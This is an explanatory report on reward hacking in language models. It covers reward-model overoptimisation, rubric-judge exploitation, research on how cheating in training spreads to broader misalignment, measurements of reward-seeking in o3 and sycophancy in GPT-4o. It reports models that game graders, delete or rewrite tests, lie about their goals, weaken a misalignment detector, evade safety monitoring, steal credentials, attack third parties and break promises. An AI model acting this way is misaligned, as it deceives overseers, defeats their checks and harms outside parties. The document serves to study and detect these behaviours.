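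Random errors in the reward model explain only part of the curve. If its score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real improvement and half is error. Such errors slow progress but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the ones in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and training will keep lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

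### What a distance penalty can do

A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model keeps the model on the early part of the curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, because models trained with and without it had the same true quality at the same KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

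The developer also has to choose the strength of the penalty without knowing where the peak is. KL divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed, but not whether the change matters. A new writing style can raise it a lot without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and barely raise it.

The 2022 curve describes GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They cautioned that the curve might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

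Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. As long as K is smaller than log M, moving further from the starting model can still help. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers, and going further risks overoptimisation. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the data, but very slowly. Doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise the ceiling by less than 3%.

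To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. But log M alone explained 99.0%, so the result is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The experiments also didn't use reinforcement learning, since the researchers only picked or reweighted answers from an unchanged model. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, which is much less than reinforcement learning usually uses.

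### A weak judge or an incomplete rubric?

A rubric reward can fail because the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another.

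Three judges that played no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of these three on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of this new credit all three outside judges rejected.

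| Training judge | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, all three outside judges rejected about two thirds of the credit the model was newly getting. A judge that grades 83% of ordinary answers correctly can therefore still be a poor training signal, because training reinforces the answers that benefit from its mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credit again rose by about 25 percentage points. All the runs included a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it did not prevent this.

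The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. Suppose a criterion for the burn question asks for 20 minutes of cooling and an explanation of why ice does harm. The most common mistake would be to give full credit for the cooling advice alone. A judge might also treat the explanation as implied when the answer never gives it, or accept a general warning about cold instead. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

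On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that doctors helped write, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the model reached 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model learned to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so researchers could not use it to decide when to stop training.

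To study the rubric itself, they asked the three outside judges to compare answers from before and after training in the medical run that used the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

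| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Over training, the share of content criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones.

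About three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to things an answer should contain, so the gains on that benchmark look less reassuring. When the outside judges rated answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the trained model again scored lower overall, though by only about a quarter of a point.

These findings warrant caution. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have widened the gap. No doctors compared the answers from before and after training. Each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' balance and the longer answers is only a correlation.

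### Planting a bias to see when exploitation begins

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was there. The first judge's score shows whether the answers are really improving.

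The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-4B to test each feature on two tasks, following instructions (with the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (with HealthBench). They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the extra reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

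Hacking began in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the run with warm phrases in instruction following and the run with the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because the model rarely produced these features in those tasks.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio before hacking | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
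| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of finding the feature were half as high in good answers as in bad ones. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. A plausible explanation is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. A warm closing phrase that often appears in good answers is therefore reinforced along with them, even though it contributes nothing. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so it took much longer to spread. With only three runs per task, this pattern is only suggestive.

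Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which was also the hardest for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus changed when hacking began, but it still began later for features with lower odds ratios.

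The hacking made the models worse at their tasks. Training with the unbiased reward raised the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the unbiased reward raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, often fell little or not at all. The instruction-following model that had learned to praise itself even scored slightly higher than the original (10.5 against 10.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same habits.

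They also built an agent to find when the hacking began using only the training records, not the first judge's scores. Its best version was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format had spread gradually. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at fixed intervals, missed the hacking in three runs. The agent did better because it compared early and late answers, since a polite closing phrase looks harmless in any single answer.

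A bonus of 0.5 for one easily recognised feature is a much cruder bias than most real judges have, so the exact onset steps are weak evidence about other training runs.

### Is better checking enough?

Better checking helps a great deal, but it isn't enough. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, ratings given without a rubric fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the stronger one. In science, they fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. The stronger judge prevented more than half of the loss in both fields. But even in the best case, the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

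Even a perfect judge would leave the remaining gap, because it would still apply the same list of criteria. Similarly, even if the points in CoastRunners were counted perfectly, an agent would still earn more of them by circling the lagoon than by finishing the race.

More accurate checking therefore works best where the criterion is right and the judge misapplies it. Wang and colleagues' experiment is such a case by design, since removing the planted bonus restores the intended reward. A developer first has to find out whether the criterion is wrong or the judge is misapplying it. One way is to compare outside judges with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

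### How the three kinds of grader fail

Wang and colleagues contrast the explicit rule-breaking typical of verifiable tasks with the subtler ways agents exploit rubric judges, such as flattery, self-praise and excessive length. Some of these tactics also work on learned reward models.

| | Verifier | Learned reward model | Rubric and judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical exploit | Code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or changes to the tests themselves | More of a feature that went with good answers in the comparisons, such as length | Extra content that matches the list, or phrases that the judge favours |
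| Usual cause | Tests that cover too little, or that the agent can reach | Answers unlike those that people compared | A judge that credits too much, or a rubric that omits common faults |
| What exposes it | Reading the code, hidden tests, a record of changed files | Fresh human judgments of recent answers | Outside judges, both with and without the rubric |
| What a stronger grader improves | It catches more wrong solutions, but tests within the agent's reach stay vulnerable | True quality peaks later and higher | It gives less false credit, but the rubric's omissions remain |

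A developer can usually prove that an agent has cheated a verifier. If a program returns the expected test results without calculating anything, anyone who reads the code can see it. Failures of reward models and rubrics are harder to prove. Every sentence in a padded medical answer may be true, and each may earn a point on the rubric. Someone has to judge the answer as a whole to see that a shorter one would have served a worried patient better.

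## What does a model carry over from exploitable training?

A developer who catches a coding model rewriting its tests can usually lock the test files. But by then training has reinforced the rewriting, and the model will use the changed weights in every later task. How it behaves in those tasks depends on what it learned from the reward, which developers can't infer from its score.

### Three possible lessons

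Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug during training, but it deletes the failing test instead and receives full reward. The training update makes the deletion more likely and strengthens whatever inside the network led to it. The model could have learned at least three different lessons from this.

The model may have learned a local trick, such as deleting failing tests in one kind of repository. It may have learned a general habit of working out what the grader checks and doing whatever satisfies it. Or its view of its own character may have changed, so that it now acts like an assistant that cheats. This last change is plausible because language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the features a network uses to simulate a character sit between its input and its choice of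 words, so training may reinforce them along with the words.

| What the model learned | In a task with a different loophole | When it comes to believe the grader wants something else | In a conversation with no grader in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local trick | Cheats no more than before | No change | Normal behaviour |
| A habit of pursuing the score | Cheats if it expects the cheat to score well | Does what the grader now wants | Hard to predict, but no special reason to do harm |
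| A changed view of its own character | Cheats more often | Little change | May lie or do harm even though nothing rewards it |

A model can learn more than one of these lessons, and it may apply them in different settings.

Researchers use "reward-seeking" for the general habit of acting on one's beliefs about what the grader will score highly, even where users or developers want something else. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse it with reward hacking. The circling boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward but didn't seek it, because it had no concept of a reward. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it if it sees that it could write the expected test results straight into its code, but solves the problem properly because it thinks a grader would notice. If it thinks nobody would notice and writes in the results, it does both. A model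 that solves the problem without considering the score does neither.

The coding model that behaves well to avoid being caught is the hardest of these to detect, because its output looks the same as an honest model's.

There is some direct evidence that a model's picture of itself can affect how much it cheats. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but contained no examples of it. The models then hacked rewards more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the work preliminary.

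### Exploits that spread to other tasks

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments suggesting that models learn more than local tricks from exploitable training, so closing one loophole may not remove most of the harm. The researchers built four training games, each with a deliberate loophole. In the first, a model could give unsafe answers without penalty when the writing style of a request suggested that it didn't come from an auditor. In the second, the model reported whether its own answers were correct and was rarely audited. The third scored summaries by how many word sequences they shared with a reference text. The fourth asked for code in a file that also contained the score, which the model could edit.

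Models found and exploited the loopholes in almost every case. Sometimes they came across an exploit by chance and training amplified it. In the summary game, the exploit earned reward from the start. Models that had learned one exploit generally used and discovered others more readily. A second model trained to imitate one that cheated well also cheated more. A company that reuses successful attempts as training examples could therefore pass the tendency to cheat on to its next model.

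These results show that cheating can generalise to more cheating. They don't distinguish a model that pursues the score from one that has come to act as a cheat, because both would use a new exploit they found. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at behaviour that no grader rewards.

### Cheating on Anthropic's own coding tasks

Anthropic published such a study in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers first gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

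It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then made up a reassuring answer about wanting to help people. In another test, the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, the term for an AI system acting against its developers' intentions.

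The model lied about its goals, though nobody had trained it to deceive. A changed view of its own character fits this behaviour better than the other two explanations. A local trick for passing tests wouldn't lead a model to lie about its goals, and a habit of pursuing the score doesn't easily explain the lie, since no score depended on the answer. The broader misbehaviour also fell sharply when the training prompts explicitly allowed hacking, which suggests that the framing of the cheating mattered as well as the cheating itself.

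Anthropic tried to correct the model with RLHF. Afterwards it behaved well in ordinary chat but was still misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in chat could conclude that the problem had gone away.

The result depends on how the model learns to cheat, and perhaps on which model it is. The hints came partly from synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which researchers train a model on invented documents that present a claim as true, until the model treats the claim as knowledge. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study on competition programming problems, using versions of the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but broader misalignment appeared only in some runs.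 The worst individual examples came from models that learned about the hacks from their prompts, although some runs with synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Misalignment was also more common in a set-up where the model reasoned about the hack before using it.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that models that discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone didn't develop the extreme misbehaviour that Anthropic had seen. One possible explanation is that hints and documents present cheating as a known kind of misconduct, with its associations, while a model that finds a loophole on its own may learn only that it works. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and amount of training, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

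### Training on 80 hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a much larger experiment. They trained a large model, in the class of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, and called the result Hacker-Opus. They consider this training a plausible stand-in for a real run in which the developer made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

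Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, as expected. The researchers then placed it in simulations based on recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked real computer systems. In one simulation, the model could use what it took to be the real internet, but its instructions ruled out any target outside the exercise. It described another organisation's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. In another simulation, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster and tried to take over the grader, all to get an answer key.

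In a third simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking an outside company and decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it anyway to get the answers.

The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorized attack in these simulations. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader appeared to reward this. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

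During these acts, the model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader, or where misbehaving wouldn't earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or pursue reward beyond the current episode. This is close to what we would expect from a model with a habit of pursuing the score. The 2025 model, by contrast, lied about its goals and weakened a safety tool.

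The researchers describe Hacker-Opus as seeking reward "on the episode", meaning that it seeks a high score on the current task and not on later ones. A model that sought high scores on later tasks might behave well under supervision to gain more influence afterwards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a researcher's comment that people often found the reasoning about reward in OpenAI's o3 model less worrying if it concerned only the current episode. That is a fair point about long-term scheming, but Hacker-Opus was willing to attack third parties within a single episode, so a short horizon does not make a model safe to use.

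It also makes the problem hard to find. The researchers say normal evaluations of Hacker-Opus's behaviour give little sign that it is misaligned. To reveal the misalignment, a test has to offer the model something to gain by misbehaving, and many alignment tests don't. Anthropic's own audits of a model it did release similarly gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the July 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

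The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. They chose the 80 environments because models could hack them, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training, with most loopholes closed, produces a model like this. Hacker-Opus also had both more reinforcement learning overall and more practice at cheating than the starting checkpoint, so either could explain the difference in their behavior. Training another copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the two effects. Still, the difference is large, since the starting checkpoint never attacks and Hacker-Opus does so in simulation after simulation. The desire for a high score throughout Hacker-Opus's reasoning suggests that the rewards are the cause.

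### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Both Anthropic studies relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't reliably show why the model acts as it does. A model may try to satisfy the grader without mentioning it, or mention the grader and then act for other reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for a measure based on behaviour. They reasoned that a reward-seeking model should change its behaviour if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something different.

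They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes in Python, where both work equally well. A language model wrote thousands of invented documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles, about who prefers which style. One copy of the tested model trained on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single quotes. A second copy trained on the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared their code:

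grader gap = (double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (double quotes when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader and its users would have a gap of about zero. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages, so that they could still detect a change in a style the model already used nearly always.

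Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work as well, because capable models may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between grader and user, took it for a test and wrote in the style the users preferred.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might copy the grader's style because it assumes that users want it too. The documents therefore include a second party whose preference conflicts with the first's, which rules out this explanation.

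To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers note that the unmodified model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its preference least well. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at placing it on an absolute scale.

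### The trend in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing, in both directions, of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

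The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party it was compared with. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. These gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had just learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. The researchers examined several such explanations, and none accounted for the trend.

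The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less certain on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on a set of agentic programming exercises. The agentic exercises are perhaps the closest of these to everyday work.

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

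| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The belief again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

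Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the same rate as the copy that reached 87%, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then mostly kept its promise, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. Its honesty therefore depended on what the model believed the grader rewarded. If a model like this behaves well in an alignment test, it may only have guessed correctly what the test rewards.

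In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that these would fail if it stopped, so it should make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such reasoning is. Across their reward-seeking tests, the two o3 checkpoints they examined reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

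The same method can also be used to test whether learning to hack makes a model seek reward. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained two open models to hack. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model followed the grader when choosing between two ways of building a list in Python.

| Model | Grader gap before training to hack | Grader gap afterwards |
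|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The way a program builds a list is unrelated to cheating on tests, so learning a purely local trick would not have changed these gaps. The increase for Kimi K2.5 is much smaller. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that this matches Redwood's impression of how strongly inclined to hack each model had become.

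Evidence from inside more recent models is less direct. According to Anthropic's system cards, which Højmark and colleagues cite, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Fable 5, the internal difference between environments that were easier and harder to hack grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A reward-seeking model would need to be aware of a grader, but a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it against users.

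### Olmo 3 does not show the same effect

OpenAI's o3 checkpoints are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment on them. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published versions from before and after RLVR. The study was a project for an AI safety course, and its code, documents and test results are public.

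The negative result on Olmo doesn't refute the o3 trend, because the two experiments differ in ways that could matter. The o3 run aimed to improve capabilities, and OpenAI reports that reasoning about the grader increased during it. RLVR was only the last stage of Olmo's training, after the model had imitated good answers and learned from preference comparisons. That stage may have been too short or too narrow to build a general habit. The earlier stages may also have given Olmo a firmer tendency to follow its users than the o3 checkpoints had, since those had no safety training.

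Olmo may also have a less clear concept of what a grader is. The method assumes that the tested model already connects the word with whatever scores its work. If it doesn't, learning a grader's preferences from thousands of documents shouldn't affect its code.

Researchers also can't assume that a model recalls the documents when they are relevant. Recall was low on some tasks even in the original study. A model that doesn't recall the grader's preferences will show no gap, regardless of its goals. Differences in the training technique are a less likely explanation. Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights, while vigji trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. But the original study also used adapters for gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps in that model.

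The unmodified Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points on the list-building choice, so the grader had little effect on some models even in the original study. A useful next check would be to train a version of Olmo to please its grader and see whether the method detects it. If it did, the negative result would be stronger evidence that the original Olmo was not trying to please its grader, because a failure of the method would be a less likely explanation.

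Olmo models have shown other problems in this area. After learning to hack, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was among the most misaligned in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. On safety tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RLVR than Olmo 3 of the same size, mentions roughly twice as often that it may be under evaluation. These findings are compatible with vigji's, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader, and training that rewards cheating differs from ordinary RLVR.

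### How training could select for a trait

The experiments don't show why the same kind of training would produce a local trick in one model and a general habit in another. A simple formula from the study of natural selection can illustrate how this might happen, though real training is more complicated.

Suppose a share p of a model's attempts shows some trait, such as checking how the grader works before starting. Attempts with the trait score A more on average than attempts without it. The average over all attempts is then higher than the average without the trait by pA, so attempts with the trait beat the overall average by (1 − p)A. If each update increases the share of a behaviour in proportion to how far it beats the average, then to first order

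Δp ≈ η p(1 − p)A

where Δp is the change in the trait's share and η (eta) is the size of the update. When p is 0.1 and A is 0.1, the product p(1 − p)A is 0.009. With η set to 1, the trait's share rises from 10% to 10.9%.

Rare traits spread slowly, just as a model learns slowly from rare successes. If the advantage stays at 0.1, a trait that starts in 10% of attempts takes about 22 updates to reach 50%, and one that starts in 0.1% takes about 69. Hints about hacking could matter so much partly because they raise the starting share, so hacking needs fewer updates to become common.

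The formula also shows why reward-seeking is hard to train away. If an honest model and a reward-seeking one both do what the grader rewards, they earn the same score, so A is zero and training favors neither.

Traits don't change independently, because they all depend on the same weights. A change that helps one trait may also change another. The product p(1 − p)A is the covariance between the trait and the reward, which measures how closely the two vary together across attempts. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that a trait can initially move in the opposite direction to this covariance. Ordinary policy gradients move a model further along some directions than others, because a small change to the weights affects some aspects of its output much more than others.

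Answer length, the trait the paper studies, can increase at first even when longer answers score worse overall. In an invented example with two directions of change, length and reward rise together slightly in the first direction, contributing +0.1 to their covariance. In the second, longer answers score worse, contributing −0.3, so the total is −0.2. But if the model is ten times as sensitive in the first direction, the effects on length are 10 × 0.1 = +1.0 and 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3, and answers initially get longer. Someone who looked only at which traits went with high scores would have predicted shorter answers.

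Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it and tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want researchers to compare measured quantities instead of arguing about whether training "should" produce a trait such as reward-seeking. They also want to identify which pressure a developer would have to remove.

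The variety of training environments may also matter. Reward-seeking can work in many environments, whereas a local trick works only where its loophole exists. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The selection formula roughly shows why. As an example, a training run might have 200 updates, each favouring cheating over honest work by 0.1. At the start, for every 10,000 honest attempts, there are 100 that use a local trick and one in which the model works out what the grader rewards. If all the updates come from one environment, both kinds of cheating grow equally fast, and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the updates are instead divided equally among 20 environments, each with its own loophole, only ten updates favour each local trick, and its ratio to honest work grows less than threefold.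 All 200 updates still favour working out what the grader rewards, which comes to account for almost all attempts.

This calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the next. If each environment in effect teaches a separate version of the habit, the habit loses its advantage. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting share.

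Developers have good reasons to train models in varied environments, since variety normally counters narrow learning. A model trained on many kinds of repository is less likely to depend on the quirks of one test framework. But variety alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a general habit of satisfying the grader, because solving problems as intended also works everywhere. That depends on whether the environments consistently give more reward for satisfying the grader than for doing the work. If only a few do, the rest do little to reinforce the habit.

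The hypothesis might also help explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, if o3's run covered a wider range of tasks. But comparing these two models can't test it, because they differ in so many other ways. A better test would train some copies of one model on few environments and others on many, for equally long and with equally serious loopholes in each, and measure the grader gap in both groups.

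## What happens when feedback continues after training?

Training ends when a developer stops updating a model's weights, but an agent in use still acts, sees the result and tries again. Users' ratings may also go back to the developer, who can use them in the reward for the next version. Both kinds of feedback can push behaviour towards a proxy, much as training does.

### Optimising with fixed weights

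In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model causes harm while pursuing a goal during use. In their main example, an agent runs a social media account and has to increase engagement. It writes a post, sees how people respond, and puts its old posts back into its context before writing the next version. Controversial wording draws more responses, so the agent makes the posts more controversial. This raises engagement but also makes the posts more toxic, which nobody asked for.

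In another example, an agent trying to pay a bill gets an error because the account has too little money, so it moves money from a different account without asking. Here the feedback changes the agent's plan, whereas in the first example it changes the wording of a post.

A little selection in each round can add up quickly. Suppose the agent posts five versions, keeps the most popular one and writes five variations on it, for ten rounds. Picking the best of n random samples moves a model's output by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.81 when n is 5. Ten rounds can therefore add up to about 8.1, roughly the same as picking the best of 8,192 independent posts, even though the agent writes only 50. A test of a single post would measure the model before any of this selection.

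*COBALT* (2026) looked for the same effect in programming by giving models tests with wrong expected results. The models could change only their own code, not the tests. Even the latest models often followed the incorrect feedback and moved away from a correct solution.

An automatic program can also use feedback to rewrite a model's instructions without changing its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used such a program to increase the reward a model earned. Where the reward had a loophole, the rewritten instructions described how to exploit it in plain language that a person could read. A model can therefore start exploiting a loophole without any change to its weights.

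### When users' ratings become part of the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains such models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

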